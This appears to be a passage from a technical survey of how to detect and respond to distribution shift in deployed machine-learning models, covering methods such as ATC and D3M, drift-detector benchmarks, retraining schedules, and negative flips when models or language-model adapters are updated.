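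The assumption also makes fast detection possible. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) studies how to detect a change in class frequencies as unlabelled data arrive. In the example, an operator could run CUSUM on whether the filter blocks each message. With a threshold of ln 100,000, it would detect a rise in the block rate from 14% to 26% after about 230 messages, without waiting for labels. Input statistics are therefore useful for detecting more than covariate shift, as *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) also notes.

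Under covariate shift, the operator can reweight old labelled examples so that they resemble the new inputs. In the earlier example of personal and commercial mail, each old personal message gets a weight of 0.5 and each old commercial one a weight of 3, and the weighted accuracy is again 86%. The method fails if the new mail includes a type that was absent from the old data, because there are no examples of that type to reweight.

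Reweighting can also do harm if the operator uses it to train a new model and the assumption is wrong. Ben-David and colleagues give an example with inputs between 0 and 1 and classifiers that output 1 below some cutoff and 0 above it. Suppose the old labels are 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 everywhere else, while all the new inputs lie above 0.9. Ordinary training puts the cutoff at 0.7, so the classifier outputs 0 for all the new inputs. Reweighted training uses only the old examples above 0.9, so the classifier outputs 1. The operator's data are the same whether or not the correct labels above 0.9 have changed. If they are still 1, reweighting turns a classifier that is always wrong on the new inputs into one that is always right. If they have changed to 0, reweighting turns a classifier that is always right into one that is always wrong.

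### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Many classifiers attach a probability to each answer. If those probabilities are well calibrated, so that answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, their average estimates the classifier's accuracy. But calibration on old data often doesn't carry over to new data, where models tend to be too confident.

Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which estimates a model's error rate on new, unlabelled data. The operator uses old labelled data to choose a confidence threshold so that the share of predictions below it equals the error rate. If a mail filter is wrong 5% of the time and 5% of its predictions have a confidence below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 12% of predictions on new mail fall below 0.7, ATC estimates the new error rate at 12%. This estimate can be accurate even though individual predictions below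 the threshold may well be right, as long as the number of predictions below it matches the number of errors.

In tests on image and text datasets, ATC was usually two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. For natural shifts in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the better version of ATC was off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. ATC did much worse when the new data contained unfamiliar subgroups of a known class, such as dog breeds missing from the training data. On one such dataset of non-living objects, its average error was 18.3 points for unfamiliar subgroups, compared with 10.3 for familiar ones. Average confidence was off by 29.9 points on the unfamiliar subgroups, but even an error of 18 points makes an estimate of little use for deciding whether to withdraw a model.

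Labelled examples of past shifts may not help much either. Garg and colleagues used labelled examples of shifts in familiar subgroups to correct an older confidence method. Its average error on unfamiliar subgroups fell from 24.4 points to 13.3, still higher than uncorrected ATC's.

They also analysed a simple model with one reliable feature and one that only happens to correlate with the answer. Given enough data, ATC estimates accuracy correctly if only the strength of that correlation changes. If the reliable feature's range shrinks, so that the clearest cases disappear, ATC can overestimate accuracy. If recipients stop wanting a newsletter, the filter's confidence doesn't change, so ATC's estimate doesn't either.

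### Disagreement between models

Several models can fit the same old data equally well and still give different answers on new inputs. Where they disagree, the old data did not settle the answer, and the deployed model may be guessing. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, turned this idea into a monitor called D3M, short for Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring. It has three stages:

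1. **Train.** Engineers train a neural network whose last layer produces a probability distribution over possible outputs, so that they can sample many alternative sets of predictions. The deployed model uses the average prediction.
2. **Calibrate.** They draw a batch of held-out old inputs, sample 5,000 alternative sets of predictions for it, and record the highest share of inputs on which any set disagrees with the deployed model. They repeat this for 1,000 batches.
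3. **Deploy.** They collect a batch of new inputs of the same size and calculate the same maximum. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, D3M raises an alarm if the result reaches the 90th percentile of the values from calibration.

Monitoring requires neither labels nor the original training data, which a hospital, for example, might not be allowed to keep on every device.

The guarantees apply to an idealised version of the monitor that searches through every model with a low enough error on the old data. They cover problems with two classes and assume that the right answer for each input stays the same, which rules out concept change. If none of these models disagrees with the deployed one more on the new inputs than on the old ones, the false-alarm rate is at most the chosen level plus a term that shrinks exponentially with the number of training examples. If the maximum disagreement is higher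 on the new inputs, the monitor detects the shift with high probability, and it needs fewer inputs when the shift is more severe.

Detection can also fail however many inputs arrive. One alternative may disagree with the deployed model more than before while the maximum disagreement over all alternatives stays the same or falls. The detection rate is then at most on the order of the false-alarm rate. A more accurate deployed model makes this less likely, because alternatives that are also accurate can disagree with it less on the old data.

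More disagreement may not mean more errors, since the alternatives may be wrong where the deployed model is right. Nguyen and colleagues give a lemma stating when a rise in disagreement implies a rise in error, but no shift can satisfy its condition. It requires disagreement between two models to rise by at least twice the total variation distance between the old and new input distributions, plus a margin. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. Disagreement between the models is one such event, so its probability can't rise by more than the distance. The false-alarm guarantee therefore covers only shifts that leave disagreement unchanged, a narrower group than shifts that leave accuracy unchanged.

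The experiments used three datasets on which models were known to get worse. One had heart patients from hospitals that were absent from training. CIFAR-10.1 is a set of small photographs that its makers collected to resemble the older CIFAR-10 as closely as possible, and Camelyon17 has tissue slides from different hospitals. Nguyen and colleagues compared D3M with several other methods, including Detectron, an earlier disagreement monitor that needs the training data and retrains models on each new batch, and black-box shift detection, which looks for label shift in a model's outputs. With batches of 50 inputs, the methods detected the shift in the following share of trials:

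| Method | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Black-box shift detection | 46% | 12% | 87% |

CIFAR-10.1 is the most informative case. The new photographs look so much like the old ones that three of the methods, given 50 of them, did about as well as chance. Both disagreement monitors usually detected the shift from the same number. On the heart data, however, a simple classifier beat both monitors.

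D3M's results were also noisy. On the heart data, the detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten training runs. With 200 inputs, however, it averaged at least 99% on all three datasets and varied by only about a point. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the noise comes from sampling the last layer, and they report that D3M is sensitive to its settings. The sampled outputs mostly agreed with the average, so the researchers also drew each answer at random according to its probability. As a result, an input the model is unsure about adds to the disagreement even if every sample gives the same probabilities, so D3M partly measures confidence.

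The reported detection rates are probably higher than an operator would get. Nguyen and colleagues chose settings that gave high detection rates and few false alarms, but an operator who hasn't yet seen a harmful shift can't choose settings by their detection rate. The researchers also kept only training runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on old data. An operator could apply that filter before deployment, but might have to train several times to get a run that passes.

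A monitor for harmful shifts should also raise no alarm when a shift is harmless. Nguyen and colleagues couldn't test this with the three datasets, so they used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals and a model that predicted death within 14 days. The model's performance barely changed over the following years, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and applied it to groups with a growing share of patients over 85, its performance fell and all the methods detected the shift. This was a relatively easy test, since the death rate was 0.8% in the younger group and 7.8% in the older one.

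### Monitoring feature attributions

A feature attribution estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Shapley values, for example, assign each feature a share of the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) proposes comparing the attributions for old and new data, and calls a difference between them explanation shift.

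Suppose a spam score is a weighted sum of features. A feature with a weight of zero always has an attribution of zero, so the monitor doesn't flag changes in it, which is an advantage over testing all the inputs. If links now add one more point to the average score and unfamiliar senders one less, the scores may look the same as before, but the attributions will have changed. Mougan Navarro reports that attributions indicated changes in model behaviour more sensitively than tests based on distribution shift. They can also show which features the model now relies on more, which D3M's single disagreement figure can't. But greater sensitivity may also mean more alarms about harmless changes. Attributions depend only on the inputs and the model, so they are identical in the two newsletter worlds.

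### Predicting the errors

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) adapts Podkopaev and Ramdas's risk-tracking method by replacing the true errors with estimates from a second model. The second model predicts from each input how large the first model's error will be. Predicting these errors may be easier than the original task, because the second model only has to recognise the kinds of input on which the first does badly.

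Amoukou and colleagues use predicted errors only to flag inputs where the true error is probably large, not to estimate its size. They use old labelled data to choose one cutoff for a large true error and another for a large predicted error, above which an input is flagged. They consider only pairs of cutoffs for which at most about 20% of flags are wrong, and take the pair that catches the most large errors. After deployment, they track the share of new inputs flagged. Their alarm rule is the same as Podkopaev and Ramdas's, except that it compares this share with the original rate of large errors.

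They tested the cutoffs on four datasets, including house prices and bicycle hire. They made the first model weak on certain groups by removing most of those groups from its training data, then gradually brought the groups back. The second model predicted the size of errors poorly, never explaining more than 30% of their variance. Even so, the share of mistaken flags on the shifted data almost always stayed below 25%, though it sometimes reached 40%. The flags caught between 40% and 90% of the large errors.

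The guarantee on false alarms assumes that the share of all inputs flagged by mistake does not rise after the shift. Suppose that 10% of old predictions had large errors, and that the method correctly flagged 7.2% of all inputs and mistakenly flagged another 1.8%. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the method raises an alarm only if the flagged share exceeds 15%. If a new type of mail looks difficult but the filter handles it well, an increase in mistaken flags alone could push the share past 15%. Amoukou and colleagues don't claim that the assumption always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic settings.

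The assumption doesn't prevent missed alarms. If the method keeps catching 72% of large errors in this example, their true rate must reach about 18%, instead of 15%, before the alarm can go off. If the right answers change while the inputs stay the same, the second model will keep predicting the old errors, and the flagged share won't change.

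## Experiments that compare drift detectors

Theoretical guarantees for drift detectors depend on assumptions that real data may violate, so researchers also test detectors experimentally. They run several detectors on the same data, which contains a change at a known time, and record the correct alarms, false alarms and detection delays.

### How a detector benchmark works

In a typical benchmark, a model receives examples one at a time. It predicts each answer, then gets the correct one and learns from it. The data change at a known point, and a detector that monitors the model's errors should raise an alarm soon afterwards.

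Researchers have to decide which alarms count as correct. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, set a window of fixed length after the start of each change. The first alarm in the window counts as a detection, and they ignore any further alarms in it. An alarm outside every window is false. Their overall score is

(share of changes detected) × (1 − share of alarms that are false) × (1 − average delay as a fraction of the window)

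A detector that catches 8 of 10 changes, takes half the window on average to detect them and raises 2 false alarms scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32. An older score, the mean time ratio, divides the average time between false alarms by the average delay, then multiplies the result by the share of changes detected. It can't be computed for a detector that raises fewer than two false alarms.

Real data streams seldom record when a change happened. A mail archive contains the messages but not the times when users changed their minds about a newsletter, and they may have done so gradually. Researchers can generate artificial data instead, but these are often too simple. They can also alter real data at a chosen point, or control the cause of the change. The INSECTS streams, for example, consist of wingbeat measurements from insects in a trap. Temperature affects the wingbeat, so researchers varied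 the temperature and ordered the measurements by it to produce changes at known times.

### How many examples a detector needs

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared drift detectors that need no labels, using handwritten digits and small photographs. The researchers altered 10%, 50% or all of the new images by adding noise, by rotating, moving or enlarging them, or by making tiny changes calculated to fool the model. They also removed images of one class, and combined several of these shifts.

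An image consists of hundreds or thousands of pixel values, so most of the methods first reduced it to a few numbers. Rabanser and colleagues tried principal components (the directions in which images vary most), random projections, and autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image. They also tried the probabilities that an image classifier assigns to its classes. They then ran either a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each number, with a Bonferroni correction, or one MMD test on all the numbers together. Another method trained a classifier to tell old images from new ones.

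Separate tests on the image classifier's probabilities worked best overall. This form of black-box shift detection also detected many shifts other than label shift. It is convenient because an operator already has the classifier. The methods detected the following shares of shifts, depending on the number of new images:

| Method and shifts | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
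|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probabilities, all shifts | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Classifier's probabilities, large shifts | 32% | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| Classifier's probabilities, small shifts | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Raw pixels, separate tests, all shifts | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new, all shifts | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

These averages depend heavily on which shifts the researchers included. For example, the best method detected the removal of images from one class in only 7% of trials with 200 images. But the mildest version of this shift removed a tenth of one class out of ten, or about 1% of all images, which any method would struggle to detect.

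Some detected shifts were harmless. When Rabanser and colleagues used photographs of objects from one range of angles as old data and from another range as new data, the tests detected the shift, but the classifier's accuracy didn't suffer. The tests even found a difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, partly because the sixes slant differently. To identify harmful shifts, the researchers checked the classifier's answers on the images that looked most typical of the new data, which required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images. However, those images may also be the hardest to classify, so accuracy on them could make a shift look worse than it is.

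### Chest X-rays at the start of COVID-19

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied a naturally occurring shift. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, and a model for detecting 14 conditions, such as pneumonia. In March 2020, COVID-19 began to spread rapidly. Radiologists could easily see both the previously uncommon pattern of lung abnormalities it caused and the drop in patients with other diseases.

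The researchers repeatedly compared 500 recent images with 500 older ones, using an MMD test on compressed images and the model's outputs. They also tracked the model's AUROC, averaged over the conditions. For each condition, AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random image with the condition higher than a random image without it.

The AUROC stayed roughly stable during the first COVID-19 wave, but the detector raised alarms, with some delay, for both the wave's start and its end. Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect drift. An operator who only wants to know about harmful shifts, however, might consider the alarms unnecessary.

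The experiment can't show which conclusion is right. AUROC doesn't change just because a condition becomes more common, and an average over many conditions can hide a problem with one. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 conditions. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues point out that drift can affect such software too. They also tested repeatedly at the 5% level without correcting for multiple tests, so some alarms could have occurred by chance.

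In further experiments, the researchers replaced part of the new sample with patients from a single group. With 4,000 images in each sample, replacing 5% with patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but for patients over 65, 30% was needed. Part of the reason may be that the first change nearly doubled the share of young patients, from 6% to 11%, while the second raised the share of older ones from 62% to 73%. Rarity doesn't explain all the results, though, because the detector was more sensitive to extra inpatients than to extra outpatients, who were rarer.

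Sample size mattered here as well. With 500 images per sample, the detector never detected an increase in male patients, even when the researchers replaced half the new sample with images of men. With 4,000 images per sample, it detected the increase when they replaced 40%. The hospitals produced an average of about 130 usable images a day, so collecting 4,000 would take about a month.

### Detectors without labels on real streams

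Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024), in *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, looked for detectors that never need labels. They found 61 publications and rejected 15 of them because the descriptions were not precise enough to program reliably. After further exclusions, they tested seven detectors on 11 real streams. Only one of these streams, from INSECTS, had both sudden changes at known times and stable periods in which an alarm would clearly be false. The best settings of four detectors gave these results on its five changes:

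| Detector | Changes missed | Average delay (observations) | Average time between false alarms | Mean time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | 60% | 92 | 20,664 | 104.6 |
| BNDM | 0% | 146 | 4,927 | 33.7 |
| SPLL | 20% | 133 | 5,185 | 31.2 |
| IBDD | 40% | 211 | 2,451 | 7.0 |

D3, which is unrelated to D3M, trains a classifier to tell old data from new. It got by far the highest ratio even though it missed three of the five changes. These figures are also optimistic, because the researchers chose the best settings after seeing how they performed on this stream.

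To use the other ten streams, Lukats and colleagues judged each detector by the accuracy of a model that started learning afresh after every alarm. However, accuracy mostly rose with the number of alarms, up to a point. IBDD, which can raise another alarm immediately after the last one, led to the best accuracy on five of the 11 streams, although its mean time ratio was the second lowest of the seven detectors. They also tried dividing the gain in accuracy by the number of alarms, but this favoured detectors that raised very few.

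### The Electricity dataset

*How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation* (Žliobaitė, 2013) explained why frequent alarms can improve a model's accuracy. The Electricity dataset has 45,312 half-hourly records from New South Wales, Australia, and the task is to predict whether the price will go up or down. More than 40 experiments on drift had already used it.

A rule that repeats the last label is right 85% of the time, because the price tends to keep moving in the same direction for several hours. The price falls in 58% of the records, so if successive labels were independent, the rule would be right only 0.58² + 0.42² = 51% of the time. Of 17 published results for adaptive models that Žliobaitė collected, 11 were worse than this rule.

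She then considered a detector that raises alarms at random. Each alarm resets a simple model, which then predicts whichever label has been more common since that alarm. The model is 58% accurate if it is never reset, because it always predicts a fall, and 85% accurate if it is reset after every record, because it repeats the last label. Between these extremes, more random alarms mean higher accuracy, although the alarms have nothing to do with drift. High accuracy on these data is therefore weak evidence that a detector works.

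Žliobaitė recommended always reporting the accuracy of repeating the last label, and this comparison is still useful. Lukats and colleagues' best accuracy on the Electricity data was 85%, the same as repeating the last label. On their Outdoor Objects stream, their best result was 81%, while repeating the last label is about 90% accurate. *AIBL* (2026) still uses the Electricity data, but only to compare predictions, because the dataset has no marked drift times.

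### Injecting changes into shuffled data

A more thorough solution is to score the alarms themselves. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) shuffled each of seven real datasets, including Electricity, which removed the runs of similar labels and any drift already in the data. They then introduced a sudden or gradual change at a random point, and repeated the procedure 50 times for each dataset and type of change. They tested 14 detectors and chose their settings for each dataset using only the other six datasets.

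Their main score, F1, combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of changes detected. The table gives the average rank of five detectors for sudden changes, where 1 is best and 14 is worst:

| Detector | Features reordered | One class relabelled | One class made rarer | High values of one feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 2.7 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| STEPD | 3.7 | 2.4 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
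| ADWIN | 7.6 | 7.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| DDM | 11.4 | 9.9 | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| ABCD(X) | 1.0 | 13.1 | 13.1 | 12.7 |

SEED and STEPD, which both compare recent results with earlier ones, were the most consistent. ABCD(X), which monitors only the inputs, came first when the researchers reordered the features. It could not detect the change when they relabelled a class, because the inputs stayed the same. Its poor rank in the last column is more surprising, since removing high values does change the inputs. Most detectors did worse on gradual changes.

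Shuffling removes the daily cycles and runs of similar cases that could set off false alarms in real streams. Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that their detectors received every label immediately. Their results come mainly from one kind of model, a decision tree that grows as data arrive.

The choice of monitored model can change how drift detectors rank. On one artificial stream, Iovine and colleagues found that DDM had the highest mean time ratio of three detectors, 29.6, when it monitored a simple probabilistic classifier, but only 1.1 with a decision tree, far below CUSUM's 40.4. For their main comparison of ten detectors on 16 datasets, they therefore chose a simple model that counts recent labels in each region of the input space.

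The Page-Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, was among the worst detectors in Cerqueira and colleagues' benchmark, but Iovine and colleagues found its overall score competitive because it raised few false alarms. Iovine and colleagues used default settings and different data, so it's hard to say which difference matters most.

### Detecting changes in language models

Customers who use a language model over the internet can't see whether its provider has changed it. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares a service's answers with those of a reference model, using two-sample kernel tests similar to MMD. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses only the model's probabilities for the first token, or piece of text, in its answer. The paper introduces TinyChange, a benchmark of models with small, deliberate modifications. Its method detected changes as small as a single step of further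 training, and was more sensitive than the other methods at about a thousandth of the cost.

The same researchers designed both the method and the benchmark, TinyChange, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. They also monitored hundreds of live services and found dozens of unexplained shifts, but unlike in TinyChange, they had no record of what had changed.

### The cost of an alarm

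Every overall score implicitly weights false alarms against missed changes, but the right weighting depends on the people who respond to the alarms. On the INSECTS stream, the average intervals imply that BNDM raised about ten false alarms and D3 two or three. Suppose each false alarm takes an engineer a day to investigate. BNDM then takes seven or eight more days of work than D3 and catches three more changes, so it is the better choice if catching a change is worth more than about two and a half days of work. The mean time ratio ranks D3 first regardless of how long investigations take or how much harm missed changes do.

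How much a mistaken alarm matters also depends on what people do in response. *What Changed?* (2026) includes an artificial data stream in which only the inputs change. Detectors that monitor errors raised alarms on this stream, even with settings that had produced no false alarms on unchanged data. The paper counts these alarms as mistakes because they imply that the operator should retrain. That is debatable, since retraining on newer data might still help if the model really is making more errors.

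Kore and colleagues suggest that a hospital without timely labels could respond to a drift alarm by collecting some and testing the model again. They also say that hospitals need guidance on what to do after a detector finds drift. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* examines what has changed when drift monitors for chest X-rays disagree, and what action that justifies. Nobody had to respond to an alarm in the benchmarks, so the results don't include how long an investigation takes or how soon people start ignoring a detector that is often wrong.

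## Experiments on retraining and updating

After an alarm, an operator has to decide whether to retrain. Retraining takes computing time, labels and engineers' work, and the new model may make mistakes that the old one didn't. Keeping the old model has no immediate downside, but that model may become less accurate every day.

### How often to retrain

Suppose that retraining a spam filter costs K. Staleness also has a cost, which is the daily loss from using the old filter instead of a fresh one. If this cost grows by c each day and the provider retrains every T days, the average daily cost is

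K/T + cT/2

The first term gets smaller as T grows and the second gets larger. Their sum is lowest when they are equal, which gives

T = √(2K/c)

With K = 10,000 and c = 200, the best interval is 10 days, and the total cost is 2,000 a day. Retraining every 5 days or every 20 days would cost 2,500 a day, only 25% more. An operator who misjudged c by a factor of four would choose one of those intervals, so a rough estimate of c is good enough.

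The formula assumes that staleness grows steadily. If a new spam campaign suddenly adds 5,000 a day to the losses, the problem lasts five days on average under a 10-day schedule and costs 25,000. An alarm after one day, followed by an extra retraining, would cost 15,000. But after one day the provider may have too few examples of the new campaign to train on, so the new filter could be no better than the old one.

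New data may also bring no gain. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) examined card transactions in which 190 of 428 features had shifted significantly, yet the shift did not consistently make a fraud model worse. Retraining can also improve a model on inputs that users never query. In *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023) give the example of a model that predicts house prices for customers who want mansions. If only the prices of studio flats have changed, retraining that model wastes money.

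### Rules that take costs into account

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis built this idea into a method called CARA. For each input the model must answer, CARA adds up the model's errors on recent labelled examples, giving more weight to examples that resemble the input. To estimate staleness, it then subtracts the same figure for the model's training data, so that a task that was always difficult doesn't lead to retraining. The operator states the cost of retraining in the same units, for example as equal to 150 wrong answers.

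One version of CARA retrains when staleness passes a threshold, another when total staleness since the last retraining passes a threshold, and a third at a fixed interval. Each uses the threshold or interval that would have had the lowest cost on past data. The third version therefore finds by trial and error the interval that the square-root formula would calculate.

The researchers tested CARA on electricity prices, flight delays and forest types, with a range of retraining costs. They compared its total cost with that of the best retraining schedule they could find in hindsight. The threshold version cost 6% to 26% more than that schedule. Retraining after every ADWIN alarm cost 74% to 286% more, and retraining after every DDM alarm cost 57% to 157% more.

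CARA saved money by retraining less, but it usually lost some accuracy. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis say it was more accurate than the drift detectors, based on results at low retraining costs, but their averages over all retraining costs don't support this. On the forest data, the three versions of CARA were 66% to 70% accurate, compared with 76% for DDM and 80% for ADWIN. ADWIN retrained 43 times and CARA about 17 times. The total cost includes CARA's own estimate of staleness instead of the number of wrong answers, which favors CARA over methods that don't use that estimate.

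In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) divided time into periods and added up the model's actual error rate in each one, plus a fixed amount α for every retraining. If α is 0.1, a retraining offsets it by lowering the error rate by 10 percentage points for one period, or by 2 points for five.

The UPF method forecasts the error rates of the current model and of models that haven't been trained yet. It fits a linear regression to the records of a few past models, using when each was trained, when it was tested and how far the data had shifted in between. Because these forecasts are uncertain, UPF calculates a range of possible total costs for retraining now and for waiting. It retrains if the 95th percentile of the cost is lower for retraining now.

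These are the results on the Electricity data for four of the methods, including the best schedule in hindsight:

| Method | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Accuracy | Total cost | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPF | 2.5 | 75% | 2.24 | 0.1 | 68% | 2.69 |
| CARA, threshold version | 0.3 | 66% | 2.73 | 0.0 | 65% | 2.78 |
| ADWIN, most sensitive setting | 1.2 | 72% | 2.39 | 1.2 | 72% | 3.32 |
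| Best in hindsight | 5.6 | 83% | 1.93 | 0.0 | 66% | 2.68 |

ADWIN retrains at the same times whatever retraining costs, so it did fairly well when retraining was cheap and badly when it was expensive. UPF adjusted to the cost, but when retraining was cheap it still retrained less than half as often as the best schedule.

Over the whole range of costs, UPF came first on six of seven datasets and CARA on the other, although Regol and colleagues claim in their abstract that UPF came first on all seven. UPF beat the next-best method by 18% on photographs of wild animals and 5% on the Electricity data, but by less than half a percent on two sets of online reviews. An operator with data like those reviews would gain almost nothing from forecasting.

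### Fixed schedules and alarms

Dasari compared a fixed schedule with two kinds of trigger. One retrains when the error rate over the last 200 predictions passes a threshold, and the other retrains when ADWIN raises an alarm. Each method had a budget of 5, 10 or 20 retrainings, and every new model took some time to enter service. The artificial streams had 10,000 examples, with a concept change halfway through. The model was a simple linear classifier that stayed the same between retrainings. Its average accuracy after the change was as follows:

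| Rule | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Surprisingly, the fixed schedule, which ignores the data, did best after a sudden change, largely because the threshold rule could use up its retraining budget beforehand. The model's normal error rate was about 24%, and the threshold was 27%. With 200 predictions, the standard error is 3 points, so chance alone would often push the error rate past the threshold. When retraining was fast, the threshold rule used an average of 11.7 retrainings before the change and none after it. When retraining was slow, the rule could not trigger again until the new model was in service, so it had some budget left for the change. Its accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%,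 about as good as the fixed schedule's.

ADWIN, by contrast, often failed to detect gradual change and left most of its budget unused. The experiment therefore shows that a trigger needs careful tuning and a safeguard against using up its budget early. It is weaker evidence that schedules are better than triggers in general. For recurring changes, the threshold rule was 4 points ahead of the schedule, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

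The fixed schedule also had the highest average accuracy on network traffic and loan data, where Dasari added artificial changes to the real records. Some of these changes must have been extreme, because on the network data the model that was never retrained was right only 29% of the time on a task with two possible answers, much worse than guessing.

Slow retraining can disrupt a schedule as well. If the provider schedules a retraining every 500 predictions but each one lasts for 520 predictions, every second start falls while the previous retraining is still running. In Dasari's simulation, the system skipped those starts, so only about 10 of the 20 budgeted retrainings ran.

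When the model also learned from every labelled example as it arrived, retraining made little difference, and all three rules stayed within about 1.3 points of never retraining. But the labels arrived immediately after each prediction, which is rarely possible for loans or fraud. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) deals with delayed labels, using a method that learns from experience when to retrain. The paper reports better results than common rules of thumb, including a fixed schedule that retrained equally often. The comparison with that schedule is useful because it separates the effect of when a model is retrained from the effect of how often.

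### How much old data to keep

An operator who retrains also has to choose between training on all the data so far and training on only a recent window. Including older data reduces random error, but those data may reflect a relation between inputs and answers that no longer holds.

Suppose a provider gets 100 labelled messages a day that contain a certain phrase. About half of them are spam, and the share is rising by 1 percentage point a day. The average share over the last w days lags behind the current share by about w/2 points and has a standard error of about 5/√w points. The typical error is 5 points with one day of data, nearly all of it random, and 15 points with 30 days, nearly all of it lag. The best window is about four days, with a typical error of roughly 3 points. If the share weren't changing, a longer window would always be better.

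The best window therefore depends on the speed of change and the amount of data, and it can differ between parts of the same model. A rare phrase needs a longer window than a common one. Old data can also become useful again, for example when Christmas mail returns. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis trained each new model only on the latest batch, and Dasari used a buffer of recent examples, so their experiments don't compare the two choices. On Dasari's loan data, however, a model that learned continuously was 70.2% accurate with scheduled retraining and 71.5% accurate without it. Dasari attributes the difference to retraining on a small recent buffer, which discarded some of what the model had learned each time.

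### Negative flips

Suppose a new spam filter raises accuracy from 90% to 92%. Out of 100 messages, it might correct 7 of the old filter's mistakes and introduce 5 negative flips, which are messages the old filter got right and the new one gets wrong. With the same two accuracies, there could be anywhere from 0 to 8 negative flips, and there would be about 7 if the filters' errors were independent. Customers will notice if their invoices start going to the junk folder, but the number of negative flips can't be determined from accuracy alone.

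Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) showed in *Positive-Congruent Training* that flips occur even when the data and design stay the same. They compared two image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. Both were 78.3% accurate on ImageNet, but they differed on 10.4% of the test photographs. Replacing one with the other would therefore cause negative flips, where the new model gets wrong what the old one got right, on about 5.2% of the photographs, with no gain in accuracy. A formula for retraining based on computing time and labour leaves out these new errors.

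To reduce it, Yan and colleagues adapted distillation, which trains a new model to imitate an old one's outputs. Ordinary distillation also copies the old model's mistakes. Their version, focal distillation, penalises differences from the old model on every training example, but the penalty is six times as large where the old model was right. They tested it by training a smaller network twice on ImageNet:

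| Training method | New model's error rate | Negative flips, share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| More weight on examples the old model got right | 29.34% | 5.72% |
| Ordinary distillation | 31.12% | 3.90% |
| Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| Ensembles of 16 networks | 25.98% | 1.70% |

Focal distillation removed almost two thirds of the negative flips and raised the error rate by only 0.2 points. In the last row, both the old and the new model average the outputs of 16 networks, which cancels out much of the randomness of training. Yan and colleagues consider this too expensive for large services.

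The benefit was much smaller when the new model had to learn more classes. With 1,000 classes instead of 500, ordinary training caused 8.05% negative flips on the original classes, and the better version of focal distillation reduced this only to 7.07%. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) focuses on the margin between the right class's score and those of the other classes. When this margin is small, a slight change in the model can flip even a previously confident answer, so the method tries to preserve the margins of the original classes.

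Backward compatibility can also mean that a new model's numerical representations of data work with those the old model produced. A photo search service, for example, stores a representation of every photo, and if the new model is compatible, the service doesn't have to process its whole collection again. Yan and colleagues tried a training method designed for this purpose, and it left 6.39% negative flips, almost as many as ordinary training. Models can thus work with the same stored data and still give different answers. *RAGFlip* (2026) counts negative flips query by query when an operator replaces a retriever, the component that finds documents for a language model, with one trained independently.

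### Updates to language models

Many companies customize a general language model for their own task by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights. When the model's maker releases a new version, a company has to retrain its adapter. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, found that this causes negative flips, cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, even when the company's training procedure stays the same.

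To reduce negative flips, they train the new adapter further. If the adapter currently predicts a piece of text correctly, they train it to match the ordinary updated model on that text. Otherwise, they train it to match the old model. The method reduced negative flips by up to 40%, for example in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, two versions of Meta's language model.

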